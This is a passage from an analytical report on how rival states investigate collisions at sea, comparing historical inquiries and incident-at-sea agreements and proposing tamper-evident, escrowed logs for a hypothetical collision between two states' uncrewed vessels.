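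The two governments never agreed on a cause. China's foreign ministry said the EP-3 "suddenly turned" and struck the fighter with its nose and left wing. American officials said the plane was on autopilot, flying straight and level, when the fighter hit it. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concludes that the fighter pilot, Wang, apparently misjudged a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the crew. The service works for the US Congress, and no neutral body checked its conclusion.

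China held the damaged aircraft and could question the pilot of a second fighter that had been nearby. The United States could question its own crew only after their release. It also had a video from January of the same fighter coming within 20 feet of an American plane, and a record of its formal protest in December about dangerous interceptions. This was good evidence of a habit, but it did not show who had turned on 1 April.

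American diplomats treated the crew's release as more urgent than finding the cause. One of them recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from an archive of diplomats' oral histories, that the main concern was to learn the crew's condition and get them released early. China was demanding a formal apology. Secretary of State Colin Powell said on television that the United States was sorry for the pilot's widow "no matter what the fault was", but that this did not mean accepting responsibility.

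Officials on both sides exchanged drafts, and on 11 April the US ambassador signed a letter whose English wording both sides had agreed on. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the loss of the pilot and "very sorry" that its plane had entered Chinese airspace without verbal clearance, but with these phrases it conceded nothing about the collision. China announced it was releasing the crew on humanitarian grounds.

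The letter also promised a meeting on the cause of the accident. Officials met in Beijing on 18 and 19 April but produced no shared account. China then refused to let the Americans fly the repaired plane home. Technicians from the plane's manufacturer cut off the wings, tail and engines, and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried the parts away, finishing with the fuselage in early July. The contract for dismantling and recovery cost up to $5.8 million. China sent a bill for about $1 million, which included the cost of detaining the crew. The United States offered $34,567, and China rejected it.

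### Scarborough Shoal, 2025

The collision of two Chinese government ships on 11 August 2025 was unusual because the best public evidence came from a third party. The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guard and PLA Navy Collide Chasing Philippine Cutter* (2025) reports that a Chinese coast guard cutter and the navy destroyer *Guilin* were both trying to intercept a Philippine patrol vessel, the *Suluan*, about 10.5 nautical miles east of the shoal. The Philippine Coast Guard filmed the cutter's bow crumpling against the destroyer's side and released the video the same day.

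Observers of that footage explained the collision differently. A Philippine spokesman blamed a "risky maneuver" by the cutter, according to TWZ's *Chinese Destroyer Rips Bow Off Chinese Coast Guard Cutter* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the destroyer came in from the right and rammed the cutter. Janes, a defence publisher, took the collision as a sign that Beijing had authorised its navy to ram opponents with reinforced bows. The Maritime Executive later gave a simpler account, in which the *Suluan* sped up and got clear, leaving the destroyer directly in front of the cutter.

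If the destroyer did approach from the cutter's right, the crossing rule would have required the cutter to keep clear. But both ships were manoeuvring hard around a third, and the destroyer was cutting across on purpose, so a court would probably have blamed both. No court will rule on the collision, because both ships were Chinese and no other state had a claim for the damage. China has published no inquiry.

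At the time, China's coast guard said it had expelled Philippine vessels from the area and did not mention a collision. Philippine officials offered help. They also noticed four people on the cutter's bow before the impact and none afterwards, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guard Appears to Run MOB Search After Collision*. Almost a year later, the cutter's parent force honoured two sailors, aged 21 and 25, who had died that day. Reuters' *Two Chinese coast guard personnel marked as “martyrs”* (2026) calls this the first apparent acknowledgement of deaths. The sailors' official profiles, quoted in BSS's *China confirms sailors died in 2025 South China Sea collision* (2026), refer only to a "rights defense operation".

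### The five cases compared

| Case | Who sat | Who held the evidence | Finding on fault | Accepted by both sides? | What they paid or said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank | Five admirals, one each from Britain and Russia | Both sides | Majority held the Russian admiral responsible | Yes, despite the Russian member's dissent | Russia paid about $300,000 |
| *Red Crusader* | Two lawyers and a shipping inspector, all neutral | Both sides | Trawler inside the limit and escaped arrest; frigate used too much force | Yes | Both waived all claims |
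| Flight 007 | ICAO investigators, twice | The Soviet Union held the recorders until its collapse, then Russia | Crew off course unawares; controllers assumed a military target | Not in 1983; Russia cooperated in 1993 | Soviet government refused compensation |
| EP-3 | Nobody; officials met once about the cause | China had the plane, the United States its crew | None agreed | No | "Very sorry", twice; China rejected $34,567 |
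| Scarborough Shoal | Nobody, as far as the public knows | China, apart from the Philippine video | None published | Not applicable | China honoured two dead sailors a year later |

### Why some inquiries worked

An inquiry can succeed by establishing what happened or by ending the dispute. The EP-3 letter ended a crisis without establishing what had happened. ICAO's second report established a great deal, but it came years after the crisis it examined had ended. Three possible explanations of success look different depending on which of these results is meant.

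The inquiries may have worked because both governments wanted a way out. Russia could hardly risk making a second enemy in 1904, and Denmark and Britain were allies with a fishing dispute. This explains fairly well which states settled, but not which ones established the facts, since China and the United States also wanted a way out in 2001 and left the cause unresolved. The explanation is also partly circular, because the settlement is often the best evidence that both sides wanted one. It would be more useful if that wish could be detected in advance, for example from a state's willingness to sign an agreement that makes the findings final.

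The cases give little support to the idea that governments accept an inquiry's findings more easily when its mandate is limited to facts. Britain and Russia asked the Dogger Bank inquiry to apportion blame and still accepted its answer. The *Red Crusader* commission was set up to examine facts, yet it ruled on whether the frigate's violence was justified. In 1983, the Soviet Union did not produce the recorders for ICAO, even though ICAO's mandate was only to find facts. The wording of the report probably mattered more than the wording of the mandate. The Dogger Bank admirals gave a clear answer on responsibility but avoided the phrase that their Russian colleague could not sign.

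Outsiders' access to evidence best explains which inquiries established the facts. Flight 007 comes closest to an experiment, because the same organisation investigated the same event twice and the main difference was that it had the tapes the second time. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union had also dissolved by then, which removed most of the reason for hiding the tapes. The *Red Crusader* panel could rely on radar measurements. Dogger Bank is a partial exception, because two of the five admirals came from the disputing states and the panel lacked important information about the firing, but its report still ended the dispute. The EP-3 crisis ended without the involvement of outside experts.

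These five cases are weak evidence because they are few and not a random sample. States have set up only a handful of Hague commissions since 1899, and a government that expects to lose has a strong reason to refuse one. Historians are also more likely to remember inquiries that produced reports. Scarborough Shoal may be more typical. No inquiry report is public, and the state that owned the ships has not publicly explained the collision.

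This suggests that State A and State B should argue less about whether a commission may use the word "fault" and more about what it will be allowed to see. But better access rules will not produce a settlement if State B does not want one.

### An inquiry with no witnesses and no dead

The Hague procedure is designed mainly for human testimony. Witnesses may not read from a prepared text, and at the end an official reads each statement back for the witness to correct and sign. A commission on A and B could still question remote operators, the officers who planned the patrols and the engineers who chose the settings, but nobody was on board and perhaps nobody was watching. The fishermen at Dogger Bank could confirm each other's accounts of the lights. For A and B, investigators would instead have to compare two sets of records, each held by a government with a reason to edit them.

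Other states might have useful radar data. The 1907 rules let a commission ask a third government for help, but that government may refuse if it thinks the request would harm its sovereign rights or safety. A navy that had secretly tracked both boats would probably refuse, because its answer would reveal how well its radar works.

Deaths and detentions also put governments under pressure. Britain and Russia signed their agreement within five weeks, and the United States and China agreed on a letter while 24 people were detained on Hainan. A and B face neither pressure, so both governments could repeat their accusations and do nothing more.

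A dispute over a collision between uncrewed boats would be easier to settle in some ways. Neither side would have to protect an admiral's reputation, although a navy may care almost as much about the reputation of a new fleet. With no deaths, a government could accept an unfavourable report with less political damage. An apology might be harder to write, however. The United States could say it was "very sorry" about a dead pilot without admitting that it had caused his death, because people express sorrow for deaths they did not cause. If State B said it was very sorry about a damaged boat, most readers would take that as an admission that it had caused the damage.

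The dispute over who owns the water would remain, but State A and State B could keep it out of an inquiry through their choice of questions, since the agreement that sets up a commission also defines the facts it examines. They could ask for the two vessels' tracks relative to each other, the time of each turn, the lights each was showing and who or what was steering. None of the answers would depend on whose sea it was. Denmark and Britain similarly settled the *Red Crusader* affair without giving up their legal positions.

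Cost is another obstacle. The parties share a commission's expenses equally, and months of work by five commissioners, their staff and software experts could use up much of the $1.6 million in dispute. A panel of three, like the one Denmark and Britain used in 1961, would be cheaper. It also took more than five months to set up that panel, and during a similar delay State A and State B could overwrite both boats' memory many times on routine patrols.

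## Recording and sharing evidence between rivals

A commission that takes months to assemble can still investigate a collision if somebody has kept the right records. Radar on a passing ship might show that vessel A turned 12 minutes after the start. It could not show whether A's software had failed to detect vessel B, had detected B and was waiting for a threshold to be met before turning, or had ordered an earlier turn that the rudder failed to make. Investigators can tell which of these happened only from A's own log, and State A may not want anyone to read it.

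### What the log should contain

Many large ships carry a voyage data recorder, the marine counterpart of an aircraft's flight recorder. It continuously records data from the ship's equipment, steering and engine orders, the radar picture, and conversation on the bridge, which often explains why the officers turned when they did. An autonomous vessel has no such conversation to record, so its log has to capture the reasons in another way.

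| Record | What it would settle about A and B | Does an ordinary recorder capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether A's radar and cameras could pick out B | The radar picture |
| Tracks of other vessels | Where A's software predicted B would go | Only what the radar display showed |
| Manoeuvres considered and chosen | Whether A's software rejected an early turn, and why | Only the orders given |
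| Software version and settings | Which reaction time A was using | Not normally |
| Operator messages | Whether anybody ashore received a warning or took control | Talk on the bridge, but not in a control room ashore |
| Clock | Which vessel turned first | Yes |

The manoeuvres the software rejected are as important to record as the one it chose. If a fishing boat had blocked an early turn by State A's vessel, the log would show that the software considered the turn and rejected it. Without that entry, State A's explanation would look as if it had been invented after the collision.

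Under the MASS Code as adopted by IMO, ships should log more than an ordinary recorder captures. The logs should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and "automated decision-making processes". Operators should keep the data for at least 30 days, protect any data stored on board during an accident, and give the logs to investigating authorities on request. The clause does not specifically list rejected manoeuvres or settings, but the Code separately says that outsiders should be able to audit the software and trace it to whoever developed or operated it.

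Thirty days would pass long before two governments could set up a commission like the *Red Crusader* panel. The Code excludes naval craft in any case, so State A and State B may record as much or as little as they like.

### The *Winslow Griesser* inquiry

A collision off Puerto Rico shows how much investigators can establish when a state vessel has no recorder. On 8 August 2022, the 154-foot US Coast Guard cutter *Winslow Griesser* was heading west on autopilot at 29 knots when it cut the 23-foot fishing boat *Desakata* in two. One of the two brothers on the boat died. The cutter's bridge team did not know they had hit anything until a crewmate who had been on a break outside told them.

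The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Coast Guard Cutter Winslow Griesser and Center-console Boat Desakata* (2023) reports that no rule required the cutter to carry a recorder. The commanding officer and the two people on watch declined interviews on their lawyers' advice. The cutter had at least 16 cameras, but its system did not record the picture from the bridge. The crew had also switched off the AIS transmitter when leaving restricted waters, as they usually did because of the cutter's law enforcement work.

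The investigators still had plenty of evidence. A mast camera with a salt-crusted lens first recorded the fishing boat 19 seconds before the impact. A visiting engineer and a trainee who had been on the bridge described what the others there were doing. The surviving brother also gave an account, as did an airline passenger who had watched from his window for about five minutes while both vessels held their courses.

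That was enough for the board to name a probable cause, which was that neither crew kept a proper lookout. But the investigators could not determine whether the fishing boat had appeared on the cutter's radar or how much the conversation on the bridge had distracted the watch. They also could not tell whether the officer in charge of the watch was tired, because his sleep record was missing pages. The board asked the Coast Guard to fit recorders, or an equivalent, to all its cutters.

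The Coast Guard's own investigators used the same evidence as the board but analysed it separately. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Investigation* (2025) found that the *Desakata* was the give-way vessel in a crossing and that the cutter had a poor lookout and was going too fast. Its summary, however, describes the encounter as head-on, which would have required both vessels to turn. The two agencies also disagree about which side of the cutter the wreckage passed.

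The recorded times are less reliable. The Coast Guard's summary gives the time of the collision as about 2.15 pm, its detailed findings give 2.10, and the captions on its camera images give 2.17. The sequence of events seems sound, because the findings place the boat 309 yards away when the camera first recorded it, a distance the cutter would have covered in 19 seconds. But the seven-minute discrepancy in the clock times is longer than the whole encounter between A and B under the published crossing formula, which lasted a little over six minutes.

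All these investigators worked for the same government and had living witnesses. Their question was also easier to answer, since a camera and a few bystanders can show fairly well that nobody was watching. An inquiry into vessel A would have to explain why software that was presumably monitoring did nothing for 12 minutes, and bystanders could not help explain that.

### Why navies keep their logs secret

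A log that clears vessel A of blame could still harm State A if shared with State B. If it showed that A first detected B at 2.4 miles on a calm night, State B would know how close its next boat could come unseen. The settings recorded in the log would reveal how near an unknown vessel can get before A alerts an operator or changes course, and perhaps A's rules of engagement, the orders on when it may use force. State B could also use a record of lost radio links to decide where to try jamming.

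The software itself is even more sensitive. A rival with a copy could search for manoeuvres that make A break the rules, as Müller and colleagues did with their simulated ship, and then send a boat to perform them.

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) observe that states are reluctant to join security agreements that demand too much openness about their capabilities. Their paper, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reports on a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and it also gives examples of rivals that accepted some inspection. The chemical weapons and nuclear non-proliferation treaties provide for verification by third parties, and the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, although the United States and Russia have both since left it. None of these treaties gave inspectors access to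 everything, and an agreement on collision logs would not have to either.

The workshop also considered shared records of AI incidents. Public databases already exist, but Shoker and colleagues note that in April 2023 they consisted mainly of journalists' investigations. A collision between A and B would probably enter such a database as two contradictory press statements. The participants left open what should count as an incident, why anyone would join, and how to ensure that reports were accurate. Other industries handle similar problems by removing names, encrypting data or using a trusted third party. Removing names wouldn't help here, because everybody would know whose boats had collided, but encryption and a third party could.

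### False positions, wrong clocks and the wreck

A log that nobody has altered can still contain false information. An AIS message gives whatever position the transmitter supplies, and somebody with suitable equipment can broadcast a false position under vessel B's identity. A newer radio system, the VHF Data Exchange System, should make impersonation harder. Amendments that IMO adopted in May 2026 are due to let ships carry it in place of ordinary AIS equipment from 2028. Under its performance standard, sets should be able to check digital signatures and authenticate AIS messages. A valid signature would show that the message came from B's transmitter, but the position in the message could still be wrong.

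Interference with satellite navigation could make a vessel's recorded position wrong. Jamming blocks the satellite signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one that the receiver accepts. An inquiry could still work out which vessel had to give way, because that depends on where the vessels were relative to each other, and each vessel's radar measures the range to the other without satellites. If spoofing had shifted both vessels two miles east on their own charts, they would still have been crossing, and A would still have had B on its starboard side. The shift would matter a great deal, though, if the governments disputed whose waters the vessels were in.

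Spoofing can also shift a vessel's clock, since many systems get their time from satellites. Even a half-minute error could make the collision look like a near miss in the logs. But motion sensors on both boats would record the same jolt, so an investigator could align the two logs at the moment of impact and work backwards. Ordinary clocks should drift too little over the preceding quarter of an hour to matter.

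If B drifted after the collision and State A picked it up, State A would hold both logs. State B could then claim that State A had altered B's memory, and State A would struggle to disprove this. A government that recovers a rival's craft can also say nothing, as the Soviet Union did about flight 007's recorders, or study the craft before returning it, as China had the chance to do with the American glider in 2016.

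A state also may not collect evidence from a rival's waters without its consent. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, the *Saumarez* and the *Volage*, struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut loose 22 mines. Britain argued that it had to secure the evidence before somebody removed it. The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. The judges thought that only the most powerful states would be able to use a right to secure evidence this way.

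The same judges nevertheless relied on what the sweep had found, accepting as established fact that the mines matched the damage to the destroyers. A state that broke the law to recover a wreck might therefore be held responsible for the trespass and still win its argument about the collision.

### Proving what a log contains without publishing it

State A and State B could make their logs more credible in four steps, each revealing a little more than the last.

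The cheapest is to publish a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file or to construct a second file that gives the same string. Vessel A could close a record every minute and compute

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ, rₙ)

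where H is the hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous minute's hash and rₙ is a random number that A keeps secret. Without the random number, State B could guess a simple record such as "no vessels in sight", hash its guess and see whether it matched. Because each hash includes the one before, altering any record would change every later hash in the chain. That is what makes the log tamper-evident.

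A typical hash takes up 32 bytes, so one per minute comes to about 46 kilobytes a day, which even a poor satellite link can carry. State A's hash for the thirteenth minute would cover both vessels' turns and would be public more than a minute before the collision. Anyone altering the record of the turns would have had to do so before knowing that the boats would collide. If State A published only once a day, its staff would have hours to edit the log.

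The hash proves that the log existed in that form when State A published the string, but not that the log is true. A state planning to ram could feed a false rudder fault into the log as it was being recorded, and the hash would still match. A state could also keep two chains and later disclose whichever one suited it, so states would have to register a single chain for each vessel before it sailed. A boat that has to keep radio silence cannot publish anything until it is safe to transmit.

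The best check on false entries is the other vessel's log. Each vessel's radar measured the distance to the other, and the two figures should agree. Hashing is much more useful when both states do it, because if both publish their hashes before either sees the other's data, neither can alter its log to match without detection.

The next step is to place encrypted copies in escrow with a neutral body. A copy would survive the loss of the boat and routine overwriting of its memory, so State A could not claim that the log had gone down with the wreck. State A could still refuse to open the copy if it alone held the key, but giving the key to the neutral body would lead intelligence services with an interest in either navy to try to steal it. Splitting the key so that two of three holders must cooperate reduces both dangers. The neutral body should also ask from time to time to open an old, harmless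 record to check that the deposits are real logs, because an encrypted log looks the same as random noise.

State A could then release only part of the log. If the software hashes each minute and each type of data separately before combining the hashes, State A can disclose a few minutes and prove that they belong to the published chain without revealing the rest. For example, if the two states agree to share data starting when the vessels are three miles apart, the release would cover about the last eight minutes, including both turns, but would not reveal how much farther away A had first detected B.

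A short window can also leave out the cause of the collision, such as B's planned route or A's reaction time. The agreement should therefore include a few named items from before the window, though navies will resist sharing those most.

The last step is to rerun the software. State A would bring a sealed computer holding the version of the program whose hash it had published before the patrol. Neutral experts would feed in the recorded sensor data and see whether the program again produced the 30-degree turn to starboard at the twelfth minute. They could then change one input at a time, for example by removing vessel A from B's sensor data and checking whether B's program still turned it 20 degrees to port. If it did, B was probably following its route, and the case for an attack would be much weaker. The experts would report the results without taking the program away.

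A matching rerun shows that the inputs, the software and the recorded turn are consistent, but not that the inputs were true. If an operator ordered the turn, the rerun will repeat the order without showing why the operator gave it. A rerun that does not match is harder to interpret. Somebody may have tampered with the log, but the program may also use random numbers that nobody saved, or several processes may have finished in a different order. State A should record those details and rerun some uneventful patrols beforehand, so that the experts know how often a rerun fails to match a log that nobody has altered.

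Experts can use the recorded camera and radar data to answer "what if" questions only until the vessel in the rerun takes a different course from the real one. After that, the recordings no longer show what the vessel would have seen, so the experts need a simulation, and the two governments can argue about the simulation instead.

### What judges inferred in the Corfu Channel case

If State A releases nothing, a tribunal has to decide how much it may infer from the other evidence. The Corfu Channel judgment is a natural starting point because Albania said it knew nothing about the mines and Britain could not search Albanian files.

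Britain's most serious accusation was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer named Kovacic, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships in a Yugoslav port a few days before the explosions. Without deciding whether he was telling the truth, the judges held that his evidence did not show where the mines had gone, and that such a serious charge required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

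Britain argued in the alternative that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it. The judges refused to presume this merely because the mines lay in Albanian waters, and left the burden of proof on Britain. But they recognised that a state with exclusive control of its territory also controls most of the proof. A state it has wronged should therefore be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

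Two groups of facts met that standard. The first concerned Albania's behaviour. Its forces had watched the channel closely and fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. After the sweep, its government protested about the British ships but not about the minefield, and it held no inquiry. The second concerned what Albanian lookouts could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the mines would have taken at least two hours. The court sent naval experts to the coast, where they ran a blacked-out motor vessel past a lookout position on a moonless night. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it at 570.

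The judges found Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić, one of the five, objected that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that an inexperienced new government might behave oddly without being guilty. He called the evidence "suspicions, conjectures and presumptions". His point about the weather is fair, since the experts' conclusion depended on normal conditions and a normal lookout.

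Britain also withheld evidence. A report by the commander of the *Volage* mentioned orders known as XCU, and Albania maintained that the squadron had come to spy on its coastal defences. When the court asked for the orders, Britain's representative refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and British witnesses would not answer questions about them. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events supported. The squadron had not opened fire even after two of its ships hit mines, and the judges held by fourteen votes to two that its passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

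The two rulings can be reconciled. Albania lost because many independent facts pointed to one conclusion. The refused orders left only one gap in the record, and the court had other evidence of how the ships had behaved. This suggests that a commission could find that State A's vessel turned late even if State A stayed silent, because a reliable radar track shows the late turn. State B's silence would not prove that vessel B rammed A, because B's track has other possible explanations. The commission could still use the experts' method and send a similar boat past similar sensors at night to learn what A ought to have detected.

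### Whether a penalty for silence would bring out the logs

The two states could agree in advance to go further than the court did. Under an adverse inference, a tribunal assumes that evidence a party withholds would have counted against it. Suppose a state that withholds the agreed window takes an extra 20 percentage points of the blame, and if both withhold it, they share the loss equally. Suppose also the full logs would support a 60 to 40 split.

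| | State B releases its log | State B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| State A releases its log | B pays A $1.6 million | B pays A $4.4 million |
| State A withholds | A pays B $1.2 million | B pays A $3.0 million |

Considering only money, the rule works because each state does better by releasing its log, whatever the other does. State A gains $2.8 million by releasing if State B also releases, and $1.4 million if State B does not. State B gains $2.8 million by releasing if State A also releases, and $4.2 million if State A does not.

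But navies can afford to pay a penalty for withholding a log. If State A believes that the log would expose the sensors on its whole fleet, it will gladly give up $2.8 million to keep the log sealed. A larger penalty would help only up to a point, because a government can refuse to sign an agreement that looks too expensive. Asking for a narrower window of the log would be more effective, because it would contain fewer secrets and a moderate penalty would be more likely to outweigh the value of protecting them.

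The rule fails in the case that worries governments most, a deliberate collision. If State B's log showed that it had rammed A on purpose, State B would pay $10 million if it released the log but only $4.4 million if it withheld it. To make the two penalties equal, the rule would have to put all the blame on any state that withheld its log. An honest State B protecting real secrets would then pay $10 million for a collision that was 40% its fault. The inference from a missing record should therefore cover only seamanship, such as whether the vessel detected the other in time, and never intent.

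Penalizing a state for withholding its log also gives navies a reason not to keep one. The agreement would therefore have to treat a boat with no published chain of hashes the same as one whose owner refuses to release its log. State A might respond that jamming stopped its boat from transmitting hashes that night. That explanation should carry some weight if vessel B's log shows interference at the same time, but State B would first have to release that log.

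## Agreements on conduct between rival forces

The rules on logs would work only if State A and State B negotiated them before a collision. Rival navies have negotiated rules in the past, but about how crews behave rather than what machines record. An agreement on conduct can also help assign fault, because it can replace a vague duty, such as acting "in ample time", with a specific one that a rival can check on its own radar.

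### What INCSEA requires

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and both sides' ships and aircraft made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. On 25 May 1972, US Secretary of the Navy John Warner and the Soviet navy's commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has published a summary of its terms. *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) contains the US Navy's instructions to its officers.

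INCSEA requires both navies to obey the collision regulations and adds further duties. The regulations do not fully cover one warship shadowing another, so under INCSEA the shadowing ship must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it is watching. Ships must also stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. If vessel B turned to probe A by passing close behind it, the turn would probably have broken the shadowing rule even without a collision.

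The agreement also bars crews from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft, or endangering them by launching objects or flares towards them. Crews may not shine searchlights at a bridge or cockpit, use lasers in a way that injures people or damages equipment, or deliberately interfere with communications. Pilots may not stage mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. In 1973 the two governments added a protocol that bans mock attacks on each other's non-military ships.

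Officers can announce their intentions by flag, flashing light or radio, using the international code of signals and a supplementary code the two navies adopted in 1974. In that code, "UY2" means "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises" and "ZL3" means that a signal was received but not understood, as a Federation of American Scientists article explains. Fixed codes like these would suit a simple steering program better than spoken exchanges between bridge crews would. Each side should also normally give three to five days' notice of anything it plans that might endanger ships or aircraft.

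The complaints procedure matters most for A and B. An American crew that suspects a Russian violation promptly reports the positions, courses, speeds and signals of the ships involved. The head of the US Navy may then raise the matter with Russia's naval attaché in Washington, though according to the instructions such exchanges "are not diplomatic protests". The crew's commanders must submit a full report within 15 working days, including a chronology, a plot of the encounter and any video. The two navies discuss these reports at a yearly meeting. Crews must also report on violations that Russia alleges against them.

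The Navy considers video by far the most convincing evidence. It advises crews to keep part of their own ship in the picture for perspective and to include the other ship's wake, which shows how it has been turning. Under a similar procedure, State A and State B would each have prepared a plot of both tracks within about three weeks, without disclosing any software or publishing anything. If the plots agreed on the ranges and differed only on whether A had turned, the governments would at least know which few minutes of the logs to ask for.

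### Whether incidents fell

John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy for much of the 1980s, said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". He explained that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped" (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Soviets complained about how American pilots approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. In 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said that incidents had become much rarer than before the agreement.

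These are the judgements of an official whose own service ran the agreement, and he gave no count of incidents to support them. American counts would need to be treated with caution anyway, because in a 2022 message to its commands the U.S. Navy complained that its units were underreporting incidents with Russia, which weakened its position at the yearly talks. US-Soviet relations were also improving in the early 1970s for other reasons, which may explain some of the decline in incidents. The changes to particular practices are better evidence of the agreement's effect, because they followed specific complaints. Shugart's full report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), concludes that INCSEA reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies without ending them.

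The procedure also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. American officials counted six Soviet violations in eight days and two more later that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly meeting, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then call the agreement broken and demand a new one, and that the meeting existed to deal with such complaints. The Americans went but declined lavish outings like those of earlier years. According to Winkler, their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

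Eleven other NATO members later signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) compares them with the American text and finds mostly minor differences in wording. Dangerous encounters continued, and in April 2016 Russian attack planes flew within an estimated 30 feet of the US destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The two countries then agreed to uphold their pact, as Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016) reports. Their navies still held their yearly talks in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

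### The Black Sea bumpings of 1988

On 12 February 1988, two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed within 12 miles of the Soviet coast in the Black Sea to assert the right of innocent passage through the territorial sea. A Soviet ship warned the *Caron* by radio not to violate the Soviet border and added, "I am authorized to strike." Two Soviet warships then deliberately bumped the American ones. Nobody was hurt and the damage was light, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Vessels Bump U.S. Navy Warships*, although the *Yorktown* reported two damaged missiles.

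INCSEA applies only outside the territorial sea, and the Soviet Union regarded the ships it bumped as trespassers inside its own. The dispute was about rights of passage, which INCSEA did not address, although the *Caron*'s crew reported an INCSEA violation and CNAS treats the bumpings as an example of states breaking such agreements. The two governments later dealt with the dispute in a joint statement on the rules of innocent passage.

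State A could use the same gap because it claims the water where A and B collided. It could accept every rule in an INCSEA-style agreement and still deny that the agreement applied that night. An agreement between the two states should therefore cover their craft wherever they meet and provide that neither state gives up any claim to the water by following it.

The United States and the Soviet Union had already begun to extend their rules closer to land. In 1987 Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, suggested a forum like INCSEA's for incidents over land and territorial waters. This led to the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, which the two countries signed in June 1989 and the United Nations published in 1990. It covers accidental entry into the other's territory, hazardous use of lasers, dangerous interference with command networks,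 and conduct in "special caution areas".

### The agreements between the United States and China

In 1998 the United States and China agreed to consult regularly about safety at sea, but unlike INCSEA, their agreement did not set out rules for encounters. In March 2009 Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. The Pentagon called their conduct "dangerous" and "unprofessional", while Ma Zhaoxu of China's foreign ministry said the American account was "gravely in contravention of the facts". The two countries could discuss the incident, but they had no agreed list of forbidden acts to judge it against.

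They adopted more detailed rules in 2014, in a memorandum on behaviour when their ships meet, and added a supplement on encounters between aircraft in 2015. Both joined CUES in 2014, along with other navies around the Pacific. It covers safe speeds and distances, standard language for radio messages and what to do if a ship is disabled, according to Marine Link. More than 20 countries now take part, including Russia and the Philippines. CUES is voluntary, and China had opposed earlier drafts because their wording might have given the code legal force. State B could therefore cite a breach of CUES as evidence of bad seamanship, but not as a breach of a treaty.

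In late 2015, when the rules had been in place for little more than a year, American officers credited these agreements with preventing any repeat of two serious encounters in 2013 and 2014. CNAS notes that Chinese warships later came dangerously close to American ones several times, including in 2018 and 2023. Talks have continued, with meetings in May and November 2026.

None of these agreements fits uncrewed craft well. Shugart points out that the Russian fighters that harassed an American drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have violated INCSEA if the drone had been crewed.

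| Rule | Where it appears | Does it cover uncrewed craft? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear of the other side's ships | INCSEA, 2014 memorandum, CUES | Doubtful in INCSEA; left out of the other two, which do not count uncrewed vessels as warships. The collision regulations still apply |
| Take care near the other side's aircraft | INCSEA | Left out |
| Avoid collisions between aircraft | 2015 supplement | Doubtful, with little guidance for two uncrewed aircraft |
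| Do not dazzle with lights or lasers | INCSEA, 2014 memorandum | Doubtful in INCSEA, whose laser rule protects equipment as well as people; left out of the memorandum, which protects bridges and personnel |
| Do not jam communications | INCSEA, 1989 agreement | Doubtful in INCSEA; stronger in the 1989 agreement, which protects command networks. The 2014 memorandum has no such rule for uncrewed vessels |
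| Do not board or salvage without consent | 2014 memorandum | Doubtful, because it protects "military vessels" and a rival could deny that a small uncrewed craft is one |
| Use agreed radio channels | INCSEA, 2014 memorandum, CUES | Doubtful, because an uncrewed craft may not be able to use them |

The doubtful entries would cause the most trouble after a collision. If State B had shone a laser into vessel A's cameras, State A would call it an attack on military equipment, and State B could reply that the rule protects people and nobody was aboard.

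### Proposals for uncrewed craft

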